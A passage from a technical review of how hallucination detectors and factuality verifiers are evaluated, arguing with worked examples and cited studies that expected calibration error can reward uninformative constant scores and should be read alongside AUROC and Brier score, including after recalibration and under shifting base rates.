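The calibration step probably helped to produce the cluster. If a model's stated confidence has little to do with whether it is right, the best adjustment is to replace every score in a cell with a value close to that cell's share of correct answers. The verifier then gives nearly the same score to every answer in a cell, with a different score for each cell.

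Pooling the cells makes such a verifier look more informative than it is. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 hard questions correctly and 50 of 100 easier ones, and a signal gives 0.1 to every hard question and 0.5 to every easier one. Its ECE is 0. The base rate is 0.3 and both groups lie 0.2 away from it, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. That is higher than stated confidence's 0.0316, although the signal can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

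In the study, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 afterwards (1 would mean they ranked the answers identically). The researchers attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Part of every signal's resolution therefore comes from which cell a question belongs to. Subtracting the same amount from both agreement and stated confidence would leave agreement with more than twice as much resolution, so the published ratio may well understate agreement's advantage within cells.

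The result is weaker evidence about how other models behave. All five models are small, come from one family and judge only their own answers, whereas a verifier often has to judge another model's text using supplied evidence. The data are also complete for only about a third of the planned cells.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a larger model, DeepSeek R1-32B, and found it regularly overconfident when it stated its confidence straight after answering, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Uncorrected overconfidence would raise ECE, so stated confidence won't always have the lower ECE. Forcing the model to reason at length before its final answer greatly improved its stated confidence, which may therefore be unreliable partly because the model does so little computation before giving it.

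Agreement isn't always the most informative signal either. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes on hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in detecting correct answers, while methods based on the model's output, including semantic entropy, reached only 0.44 to 0.64. The probe in the Qwen2.5 study learned to predict disagreement, which may explain some of the difference. A developer would need to test all the signals on the specific model, and ECE is a poor way to choose between them.

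### A similar reversal among hallucination detectors

*HalluScan*, from May 2026, compares six hallucination detectors and contains a similar reversal. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered the same 150 questions, which gave 600 answers. The questions came in equal numbers from TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (school science). A program labelled the models' answers by comparing them with the datasets' own answers.

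Three of the detectors need no outside evidence:

- SE (self-evaluation) asks the model to rate each claim in its answer from 1 to 10.
- SC (self-consistency) samples five answers, breaks them into claims and measures how much the sets of claims overlap.
- SemE is semantic entropy again, with five samples. If three answers mean one thing and two mean another, its score is 0.42 on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different).

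Of the other three, NLI tests whether the claims follow from the available evidence, RAV retrieves more evidence first, and Judge uses a separate language model to estimate what share of the claims have support.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| SC | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| NLI | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| SemE | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Judge | between 0.083 and 0.510 | 0.510 |
| RAV | 0.510 | 0.454 |

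Among the four methods with the highest AUROC, ECE gets worse as AUROC gets better. SemE ranks fourth by AUROC but has the best ECE of all six methods. RAV is last on both measures, so they don't always disagree. The order of the top two, SE and SC, is less certain than it appears in the table, because averaging AUROC over the separate combinations of model and dataset, instead of pooling all 600 answers, puts SC ahead.

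SemE seems to resemble the stated confidence of the Qwen2.5 models. As with LLaMA 7B, its low ECE and near-chance AUROC suggest that its scores barely vary, in this case staying close to the overall rate of hallucination. An editor deciding which answers to check would therefore gain little from SemE, since nearly every answer would fall on the same side of any sensible cut-off. *HalluScan* nevertheless suggests that SemE's good calibration may make it more useful than SE for decisions that weigh risks.

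SemE's low ECE also depends on reversing its scores. On these small models, SemE, Judge and RAV tended to give slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to hallucinations. For SemE, *HalluScan* attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrasing their correct answers in more varied ways. *HalluScan* therefore replaced each score s from these three methods with 1 − s. Without this change, SemE's AUROC would have been 0.473.

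The correction reverses the scores but leaves the labels as they were, so it can change calibration, contrary to what *HalluScan* states. Doing the same to the ten-claim example raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.50 and lowers AUROC from 0.82 to 0.18. A developer who wanted to use SemE would need labelled answers to find out whether its scores need reversing, and the result could differ for another model. The correction lowered RAV's AUROC on the pooled answers, where a value of 0.454 afterwards means that it was 0.546 before.

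Reversing the ten-claim scores leaves resolution unchanged at 0.10, because the same claims still share bins and resolution ignores whether a high frequency goes with a high score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always wrong with complete confidence, yet has the highest possible resolution. Its Brier score is still poor because its reliability term is 1, the worst possible value. In the ten-claim example, reversing the scores raises the Brier score from 0.1865 to 0.5265.

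*HalluScan* is weaker evidence than the Qwen2.5 study because it also gives a second set of results that doesn't match the table. This set covers four larger models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but only 24 questions. NLI has the best ECE, 0.185, and the best AUROC, 0.88, so choosing by ECE would have worked. The two measures still disagree on the other methods. RAV has the second-best AUROC, 0.66, but the second-worst ECE, 0.367, while SemE has the worst AUROC, 0.45, but the third-best ECE, 0.317.

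## Recalibration that lowers the error without improving detection

Ghosh and colleagues calibrated their three signals before comparing them, as many researchers do. Recalibration uses held-out labelled data to adjust a trained verifier's scores so that they better match observed frequencies. It takes little effort and is often very effective. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of fast uncertainty estimates for language models, recalibrating with 100 labelled examples per model cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. But the usual methods work only on the score, so if a true statement and a false one had the same score before recalibration, they still have the same score afterwards, and the verifier still can't distinguish them.

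### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the adjustment that Guo and colleagues favoured for neural networks. For a verifier, it starts from the log-odds of the score p, which are 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. It divides them by a constant T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a score:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from it. With T = 2, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.35 becomes 0.42. Developers normally choose the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out data. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the verifier gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

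Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same positive number, which keeps the scores in the same order. Every factual claim that scored higher than a non-factual one still does, so AUROC stays exactly the same however far ECE falls. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't change because no score crosses 0.5. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested a range of temperatures on language models that answered yes or no to whether one variable directly causes another. ECE changed, by a lot for one model, while AUROC hardly changed.

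The guarantee that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged is weaker for systems that choose among many answers. Dividing the logits by T keeps the candidate answers to each question in order, so the system's choice stays the same, as *SupportCal* (2026) points out. But its confidence in that choice also depends on how it spreads the remaining probability over the other candidates, so two questions can swap places in the confidence ranking and AUROC can shift slightly.

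Temperature scaling can be the right fix for a verifier. For the verifier that gave 0.51 to every factual claim and 0.49 to every non-factual one, a temperature of 0.01 changes those scores to 0.982 and 0.018 and lowers ECE from 0.49 to 0.018.

### When the scores carry no information

Now suppose that a verifier's scores have nothing to do with whether a claim is factual, and that half of the claims are factual. Take a claim whose score after scaling is q. It is factual with probability 0.5 whatever q is, so its expected log loss is

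$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[q(1-q)\big]$$

The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, so the loss is lowest there, at ln 2 or about 0.693. Raising the temperature moves every score closer to 0.5 and lowers the loss on every claim that isn't already there. However high the temperature, a higher one does slightly better. The best-fitting temperature is therefore infinite, and every score becomes 0.5. The result is the constant verifier, with an ECE of 0. (On a finite sample, chance correlations between scores and labels can make the best temperature finite, but it will usually be large.)

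If the data are unbalanced, 0.5 is the wrong constant, and temperature scaling cannot shift all the scores towards the base rate. Platt scaling can shift them because it fits both a multiplier for the log-odds and an offset added to them. If the scores carry no information, the best multiplier is 0 and the best offset is the log-odds of the base rate, which gives an ECE of 0 at any base rate.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested temperature scaling and Platt scaling on the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling and to 0.008 with Platt scaling. The comparison includes neither AUROC nor the Brier score, so a verifier with an ECE of 0.008 could be good or could give nearly the same confidence to every answer.

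### Isotonic regression on the ten claims

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of a curve. It starts with the observed frequency at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower frequency than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their average frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the scores rise, then uses those frequencies as the new scores.

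In the ten-claim example, the observed frequencies from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They never fall, so the method merges nothing. Reversing the same verifier's scores, so that 0.95 becomes 0.05 for example, also reverses the order of the frequencies. The method then has to merge all ten claims, and it gives each a score of 0.5.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
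|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 → 0 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.1865 → 0.15 |
| Reversed | 0.50 → 0 | 0.18 → 0.5 | 0.5265 → 0.25 |

Both verifiers end with a perfect ECE, although one ranks most claims correctly and the other ranked them backwards. The original verifier's Brier score falls by 0.0365, which is exactly its reliability term, and its resolution stays at 0.10. (The fit is perfect only because the same ten claims serve for fitting and testing. On new claims, ECE would not be exactly 0. The ties that isotonic regression creates can also shift AUROC, although here they happen to cancel out.)

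ECE after recalibration therefore reflects the quality of the adjustment more than that of the verifier. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports the same effect in real language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. After recalibration with labels, nearly every confidence measure reached a low ECE, including those that had given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. The paper explains that the adjustment itself learns from the labels, and concludes that AUROC, rather than ECE, then distinguishes the methods.

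### A question-answering system and MacroCE

In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) found this problem in a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and picks out a short answer. They trained it on Natural Questions and also tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions are based on pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One version, the pipeline, chooses a passage, then divides its confidence among ten possible answers from that passage. Because a question could have several correct candidates or none, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE, rather than the lowest log loss, on held-out questions.

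On HotpotQA, temperature scaling cut the pipeline's ECE from 0.596 to 0.084, while accuracy stayed at 22.6%. A plot of HotpotQA results, apparently for a second version that weighs several passages together, shows every confidence between 0.1 and 0.5 after scaling, with right and wrong answers mixed throughout that range. For the second version, giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy measured on held-out questions, produced a lower ECE on HotpotQA (0.113) than temperature scaling did (0.137).

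Si and colleagues proposed the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) as a replacement. It averages the errors on correct answers and on wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight, however many answers each contains. If m₁ is the mean score of the correct answers and m₀ that of the wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-m_1) + m_0\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 - m_0)$$

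A lower MacroCE is better. A constant verifier has m₁ = m₀, so its MacroCE is exactly 0.5 for any constant and any base rate. In the ten-claim example, the factual claims have a mean score of 0.75 and the non-factual ones 0.41, so the verifier's MacroCE is 0.33, which correctly ranks it above the constant verifier. For the pipeline on HotpotQA, MacroCE was 0.474 before scaling and 0.477 afterwards. By the formula, average confidence was only 0.052 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones before scaling, and 0.046 higher afterwards.

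MacroCE detects the failure that ECE misses, but it favours scores of 0 or 1 over accurate probabilities. On balanced data, it equals the average distance between score and label. A claim with a 0.6 chance of being factual and a score of s has an expected distance of 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s. This is 0.48 for the accurate score of 0.6, but only 0.40 for a score of 1. The expected Brier score, a proper score, is lowest at 0.6. On unbalanced data, expected MacroCE is lowest when claims more likely to be factual than the base rate get a score of 1 and claims less likely get a score of 0. If 90% of the claims are factual, the score that minimises expected MacroCE for a claim with an 85% chance of being factual is 0.

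Rounding the ten scores to 0 or 1 improves MacroCE from 0.33 to 0.30, but it lowers AUROC from 0.82 to 0.70, raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.30 and raises the Brier score from 0.1865 to 0.30.

The results of Si and colleagues show the same preference. Their method, ConsCal, compares five versions of the system saved during training and scores an answer 1 if enough of them agree with it and 0 otherwise. On Natural Questions, using the share of versions that agreed as the score instead improved ECE from 0.331 to 0.267 but worsened MacroCE from 0.317 to 0.355. They chose absolute differences because squared ones favour middling scores, but they concede that some applications need a middling score to express uncertainty.

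They also asked 20 people to judge whether 100 of the system's answers were right, with five people per confidence display. Their judgements had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.48 with the raw confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Choosing by ECE would have favoured temperature scaling over ConsCal, so MacroCE better predicted which method would give the highest F1 score. With five people in each group, this is weak evidence for MacroCE, and it also suggests that temperature scaling helped people somewhat.

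### Replacing every confidence with the average

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, turned the constant verifier into a recalibration method. Their mean replacement recalibration measures a classifier's accuracy on held-out data and uses that number as the classifier's confidence in every prediction. They applied it to an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using 10,000 images to fit each method and 40,000 to test it.

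| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8514 | 0.0942 | 0.6535 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8514 | 0.0259 | 0.5683 | 0.2195 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.8382 | 0.0453 | infinite | 0.2413 |
| Mean replacement | 0.8514 | 0.0018 | 1.4466 | 0.2751 |

Mean replacement has by far the best ECE and loses no accuracy, because the classifier still chooses the same class and only the confidence attached to it changes. A paper that reported only those two measures would present it as the best method. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report little else. (Isotonic regression has an infinite log loss because it gave some correct classes a probability of exactly zero.)

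Log loss would catch this trick less easily with a verifier than the jump here suggests. Chidambaram and Ge spread the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes. From the accuracy and the number of classes, we can calculate that this accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.4466 log loss. A verifier has only one other answer, so this part of the penalty would disappear. AUROC would still reveal the method, since a constant confidence always gives 0.5.

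### Recalibrated confidence in recent models

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for temperature scaling, a baseline for its own method. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The last column gives the Brier score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, calculated from the published accuracies.

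| Model | Temperature | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.6 | 0.170 → 0.047 | 0.510 → 0.504 | 0.292 → 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 11.2 | 0.256 → 0.047 | 0.558 → 0.550 | 0.314 → 0.249 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 3.4 | 0.251 → 0.047 | 0.600 → 0.583 | 0.275 → 0.215 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.225 → 0.080 | 0.684 → 0.681 | 0.258 → 0.213 | 0.229 |

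Three of the models end with the same ECE, although their AUROCs range from near chance to 0.583. The model with the best AUROC has the worst ECE. The temperatures follow the derivation closely, and are higher for models whose confidence is less informative about whether their answers are correct. For Llama 3.2-3B, a temperature of 17.6 compressed every score to between 0.44 and 0.56, and its Brier score is still slightly worse than the constant prediction's. Platt scaling moved that model's scores to between 0.56 and 0.61, close to its accuracy of 0.576, and lowered ECE further, to 0.021, with an AUROC of 0.481.

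Scaling all the scores by a single temperature keeps their order, so it can't reduce AUROC. Hedna and colleagues nevertheless say that recalibration lowers the error by destroying information and inherently reduces AUROC. They fitted the temperature five times, each time on four fifths of the questions, and applied it to the remaining fifth. Mixing scores from five slightly different temperatures can reorder them, which probably explains the small drops in AUROC. Llama 3.2-3B's AUROC was 0.510 before scaling, so its scores already contained almost no information about which answers were correct.

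A second signal is based on the probability a model gives to its answer being true compared with alternative answers. After temperature scaling, this signal had a higher AUROC and a better Brier score than stated confidence for all four models. But stated confidence had the lower ECE for Phi 3.5-Mini (0.047 against 0.059) and Llama 3.1-8B (0.080 against 0.108), so a developer who recalibrated both signals and chose the one with the lower ECE would choose the worse signal for half of the models.

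Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, also warn that recalibrated scores can bunch near the base rate, but they blame Platt scaling, whereas their results point to temperature scaling. They had language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and they recommend temperature scaling over Platt scaling because it preserves the ranking. Yet for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.249. Nearly all their Brier scores after temperature scaling are within 0.01 of 0.25, the Brier score for always predicting 0.5, so temperature scaling probably pushed most confidence scores towards 0.5. Platt scaling may have bunched them too, but we can't tell how much without AUROC.

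### What recalibration is good for

Recalibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability. The editor in the earlier example pays for a check whenever a claim scores below 0.8. With the verifier that scores claims 0.51 or 0.49, the editor would check everything, but after temperature scaling, the editor could print the claims scored 0.982 without paying to check them. If an uninformative verifier's scores have collapsed to 0.5, the editor checks every claim, which is the right decision when half the claims are false and nothing distinguishes them from the true ones.

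Probabilities also help divide computing time between questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's estimated chance of solving a question to decide how many attempts it should get. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p). This gain is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A ranking alone doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

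In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) recalibrated hallucination detectors' scores so that developers could set thresholds according to risk. One detector's Brier score on a set of summaries fell from 0.385 to 0.198. The same method with a weaker model, OpenLLaMA 13B, ended at 0.250, no better than always predicting 0.5. Combining several recalibrated detectors added information that no single score contained. On TriviaQA, the combination had a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.143 for the best single detector.

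All these benefits require held-out data that resembles the statements the verifier will later check. Si and colleagues chose a temperature on questions that their system answered correctly 90% of the time, where ECE was 0.072. On questions it answered correctly only 10% of the time, the same temperature gave an ECE of 0.805.

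## When hallucinations are rare or common

When hallucinations are very rare or very common, a verifier can get a low ECE by giving the same verdict every time. Test sets for verifiers differ widely in how many of their statements are factual, so a verifier that is calibrated on one can be badly miscalibrated on another, even if it separates true claims from false ones equally well on both. In tests by Si and colleagues, a temperature that suited questions where 90% of the answers were correct failed on questions where 10% were correct.

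### Always giving the same verdict

Guan and colleagues tested FLAN-T5 and ChatGPT on news summaries that various models had written. Human annotators had judged whether each summary was faithful to its article, and the verifiers received the article as evidence. In XsumFaith, which uses BBC articles, 60 of 853 summaries are faithful, a base rate of 0.070. In SummEval, which uses articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 719 of 798 are faithful, a base rate of 0.901. The values for the constant verifiers in the table follow from these counts.

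| Dataset | Verifier | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XsumFaith | Constant 0 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.5 |
| XsumFaith | FLAN-T5 | 0.201 | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| XsumFaith | ChatGPT | 0.236 | 0.764 | 0.681 |
| SummEval | Constant 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.5 |
| SummEval | FLAN-T5 | 0.035 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| SummEval | ChatGPT | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.710 |

The constant verifier has the lowest ECE on both datasets. On XsumFaith, a flat "no" to every summary is enough, because the ECE of a constant 0 equals the base rate. (A constant 0.07 would do better still, with an ECE of about 0.0003.)

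On XsumFaith, the constant verifier also has higher accuracy than FLAN-T5. It rejects every summary and is right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for FLAN-T5. But FLAN-T5's scores are somewhat informative, so someone looking for the 60 faithful summaries would tend to find them sooner by starting with the highest scores. On SummEval, FLAN-T5 separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones very well, yet its ECE is about 35 times the constant verifier's.

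F1 has a similar weakness when hallucinations are common. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested hallucination detectors on answers that a language model had picked from a knowledge graph, a network of facts about entities such as people and places. About 72% of the answers were wrong on two of the three benchmarks, CWQ and PUGG. Calling every answer a hallucination therefore has a precision of about 0.72 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.835 on both. On PUGG, that beats GPT-5-mini as a judge, which scored 0.812 or 0.826 depending on how much context it received. On WebQSP, where about half the answers were wrong, the same strategy scores only 0.659.

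*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* warns that ECE is also deceptively low when a verifier is nearly always right and gives every verdict high confidence. The paper's tests were too hard for this to happen. On HoVER, where checking a claim means combining several pieces of evidence, the stated confidence of five language models had ECEs between 0.383 and 0.469. An evaluator who used only easy claims could miss that overconfidence.

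### Scoring only the flagged items

One response is to compute ECE only on the items that a detector flags, as *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) does. Language models that write code sometimes import a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then register the name and wait for developers to install it. The paper's detector looks up each imported name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. If a name is missing, the detector flags the code and gives it a hallucination probability of about 0.97. Unflagged code gets a probability of 0.

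The test set contained 1,734 pieces of code from six language models. The models wrote 1,134 of them for ordinary programming tasks, and none of these had a hallucinated import. The other 600 came from prompts that named obscure or invented libraries and account for all 244 hallucinations.

Hillah and colleagues call ECE on the full test set degenerate, because most of the code is clean and a detector that always answers 0 would already have a very small ECE. That's true for the ordinary tasks, where its ECE would be exactly 0. On the full set, its ECE would be 244 / 1,734 = 0.141, which isn't very small. The real detector's full-set ECE, calculated from the published results, is about 0.019. The objection works better against a detector that always answers 0.141, which would have an ECE of 0 on the full set.

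Restricting ECE to flagged code solves two problems. A detector that always outputs 0 flags nothing, so it has no ECE. Clean code also can't dilute the errors among the flags. If only half of the detector's 225 flags had been correct, the gap of 0.47 between confidence and accuracy would have added 225 / 1,734 × 0.47 = 0.061 to the full-set ECE, but the flagged-subset ECE would have been 0.47. In fact, about 215 flags were correct, a share of 0.956, and the flagged-subset ECE was 0.016.

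The restriction also leaves out every hallucination the detector misses, here 29 of the 244. Suppose the detector had raised only 45 flags, 43 of them correct. Its flagged-subset ECE would still have been 0.016, although it would have missed 201 hallucinations. The full-set ECE, which Hillah and colleagues consider degenerate, would have revealed the failure by rising from 0.019 to 0.116.

They recognise that the flagged subset leaves out missed hallucinations, and therefore also report a Brier score of 0.022 on the full set. Always answering 0 would give 0.141, and always answering 0.141 would give 0.121, so the detector is much better than either constant. About three quarters of its Brier score comes from the 29 missed hallucinations. (The labels come from the same kind of registry lookup as the flags, so this is weak evidence that the detector would find hallucinations by any other standard.)

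An ECE of 0.016 is limited evidence of good calibration, even for the flags themselves. Nearly all of them have the same score, 0.97, which makes the detector close to a constant verifier within the flagged subset. Its ECE there mostly compares that score with the average share of correct flags, which hides a large difference between models. At least 97% of flags were correct on code from each of five models, but only 73% were correct on code from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which hallucinated least often, leaving a gap of about 0.24 between score and accuracy.

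A second version of the detector also flags some packages that do exist but look suspicious, such as recently registered ones with no named author. It raised ten more flags, each with a probability of about 0.30. All ten count as false alarms because the packages exist, so the flagged-subset ECE rose to 0.029. Hillah and colleagues argue that a developer may still want to look at these packages, though they don't claim that the packages are malicious. ECE doesn't measure this possible benefit because the labels record only whether a package exists.

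### The same verifier at a different base rate

The base rate can change a lot when a developer moves from a benchmark to other text, even for the same task. When Guan and colleagues had language models complete the openings of FEVER claims, 90% of GPT3.5's sentences were factual, compared with 33% of FLAN-T5's. The base rate can also differ within one benchmark, as in the CWQ data that Sawczyn and colleagues built, where 63% of training answers and 72% of test answers were hallucinations.

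To see what this does to ECE, take an invented verifier that gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of factual claims and 0.1 to the rest. For non-factual claims it does the reverse, giving 0.1 to 90% of them and 0.9 to the rest. On 1,000 claims, half of them factual, the results are:

- 500 claims score 0.9, of which 450 are factual. The observed frequency is 0.9 and the gap is 0.
- 500 claims score 0.1, of which 50 are factual. The observed frequency is 0.1 and the gap is 0.

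The verifier is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 claims are factual and the verifier treats each kind of claim exactly as before:

- 820 claims score 0.9, of which 810 are factual. The observed frequency is 810 / 820 = 0.988 and the gap is 0.088.
- 180 claims score 0.1, of which 90 are factual. The observed frequency is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4.

Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.82 × 0.088 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144. A verifier that always outputs 0.9 has an ECE of 0 on these claims.

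AUROC doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the number of claims of each kind. For a randomly chosen pair of one factual and one non-factual claim, the factual claim scores 0.9 and the non-factual one scores 0.1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ties count half, so AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.9.

| Base rate | Factual share at score 0.9 | Factual share at score 0.1 | ECE | AUROC |
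|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.144 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.9 |

For this verifier, ECE at any base rate b is 0.36 × |b − 0.5|. A verifier that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of |b − 0.5|, so the same change in base rate changes its ECE almost three times as much. A perfect verifier, which correctly scores every claim 0 or 1, has an ECE of 0 at every base rate.

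The first and last rows have the same ECE but very different consequences. The editor pays 2 for a check, loses 10 on each false claim in print, and prints any claim scored 0.8 or higher without checking it. At a base rate of 0.9, the scores are too low, but they lead to the right decisions. Claims scored 0.9 are safe to print, and claims scored 0.1 are worth checking because half of them are false. At a base rate of 0.1, half of the claims scored 0.9 are false. The editor expects to lose 1 on each of them but loses 5 on average, when checking would have cost 2.

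### Correcting for a known base rate

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores without retraining the verifier. The correction uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is factual divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, and a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim with a given score is factual are the odds of the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more often factual claims get that score than non-factual ones do. For a score of 0.9 it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and for a score of 0.1 it is 1/9. The ratio stays the same when the mix of claims changes, so only the odds of the base rate need replacing. If b is the old base rate, b′ the new one and p a calibrated score on the old data, the corrected score p′ satisfies

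$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the example, the base-rate odds go from 1 to 9, so every score's odds are nine times as high as before:

- A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 81. The corrected score is 81 / 82 = 0.988.
- A score of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, which become 1. The corrected score is 0.5.

The corrected scores match the observed frequencies, so ECE returns to 0. The correction keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.9. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.055. Giving every claim a score of 0.9 also produces a Brier score of 0.09 on this data, so the uncorrected verifier was no better than a constant by that measure, even though it ranked the claims much better.

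Multiplying the odds by 9 adds ln 9, about 2.2, to the log-odds, so Platt scaling can learn this correction from labelled data but temperature scaling can't.

The developer rarely knows the new base rate exactly, but can often estimate it well enough from a modest sample. With 100 labelled claims and a true base rate of 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Using 0.93 or 0.87 in the formula instead of 0.9 would leave an ECE of about 0.02, still far below 0.144.

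The formula also assumes that factual claims still receive the same range of scores as before, and that non-factual claims do too. This is harder to check, and results from Guan and colleagues cast doubt on it. In paragraphs that language models wrote, 45% of sentences were factual when they came first or followed only factual sentences, but only 15% were when an earlier sentence was non-factual. FLAN-T5's AUROC was 0.916 on the first group and 0.841 on the second. A change in base rate alone would not affect AUROC, so the range of scores within at least one class probably changed too, although part of the drop may be chance because the second group has only 51 factual sentences. When the scores change in this way, the developer needs enough new labelled statements to recalibrate the verifier, and correcting the odds won't restore the lost discrimination.

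A low ECE on a benchmark shows that the scores matched the observed frequencies for one mix of claims. It doesn't show that a score of 0.9 will correspond to an observed frequency of 90% on a different mix. A high ECE on new data also doesn't show that the verifier has become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The package detector caught 88% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10 of the 1,490 clean pieces of code. Suppose it kept those rates in a company where 1 in 100 pieces of code had a hallucinated import, which is more than Hillah and colleagues found on ordinary tasks. Out of 10,000 pieces, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 66. Only 57% of its flags would be correct, but it would still assign each one a hallucination probability of about 0.97. Its flagged-subset ECE would therefore be about 0.40 instead of 0.016.

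## Two definitions of confidence, and verifiers that answer only yes or no

A factuality score of 0.1 means a 10% chance that a claim is factual and a 90% chance that it isn't. An evaluator can compute ECE on either number, and the choice can change the result. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, a study from October 2026, uses the probability of whichever verdict the verifier gives, which here is 0.9.

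### Decision models as judges

A decision model picks one of several fixed answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The study tests five of them (jev, d1, clef, pplx and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna) alongside gpt-6-sol, a generative model from OpenAI that writes out its verdict and its estimate of the probabilities. Each model reads a text, along with any source material or user instruction, and decides whether the text contains one specific type of hallucination. The 9,852 items come from six datasets whose existing annotations supply the labels.

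Between 21% and 70% of the items contain the hallucination, depending on its type. The study therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated items a model flags and the share of clean items it passes. On conflicts with a supplied source, pplx and gpt-6-sol both scored 0.83, and pplx cost less than 1% as much. On failures to follow instructions, pplx was still the best decision model, but it scored 0.71 against 0.79 for gpt-6-sol.

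All six models were overconfident on average. Four of the decision models had ECEs between 0.083 and 0.136, gpt-6-sol had 0.157, and gpt-6-luna had 0.187. The table gives averages over the five decision models for each type of hallucination.

| Type of hallucination | ECE | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a supplied source | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Contradiction of known facts | 0.103 | 0.70 |
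| Invented or unverifiable facts | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Failure to follow instructions | 0.145 | 0.64 |

ECE is almost the same for invented facts as for self-contradiction, but confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones better on invented facts than on any other type.

The AUROC in the last column is the probability that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The study also defines the AUROC used for verifiers so far, for ranking hallucinated items above clean ones, but reports results only for the confidence version. Those average between 0.67 and 0.73 for the five decision models.

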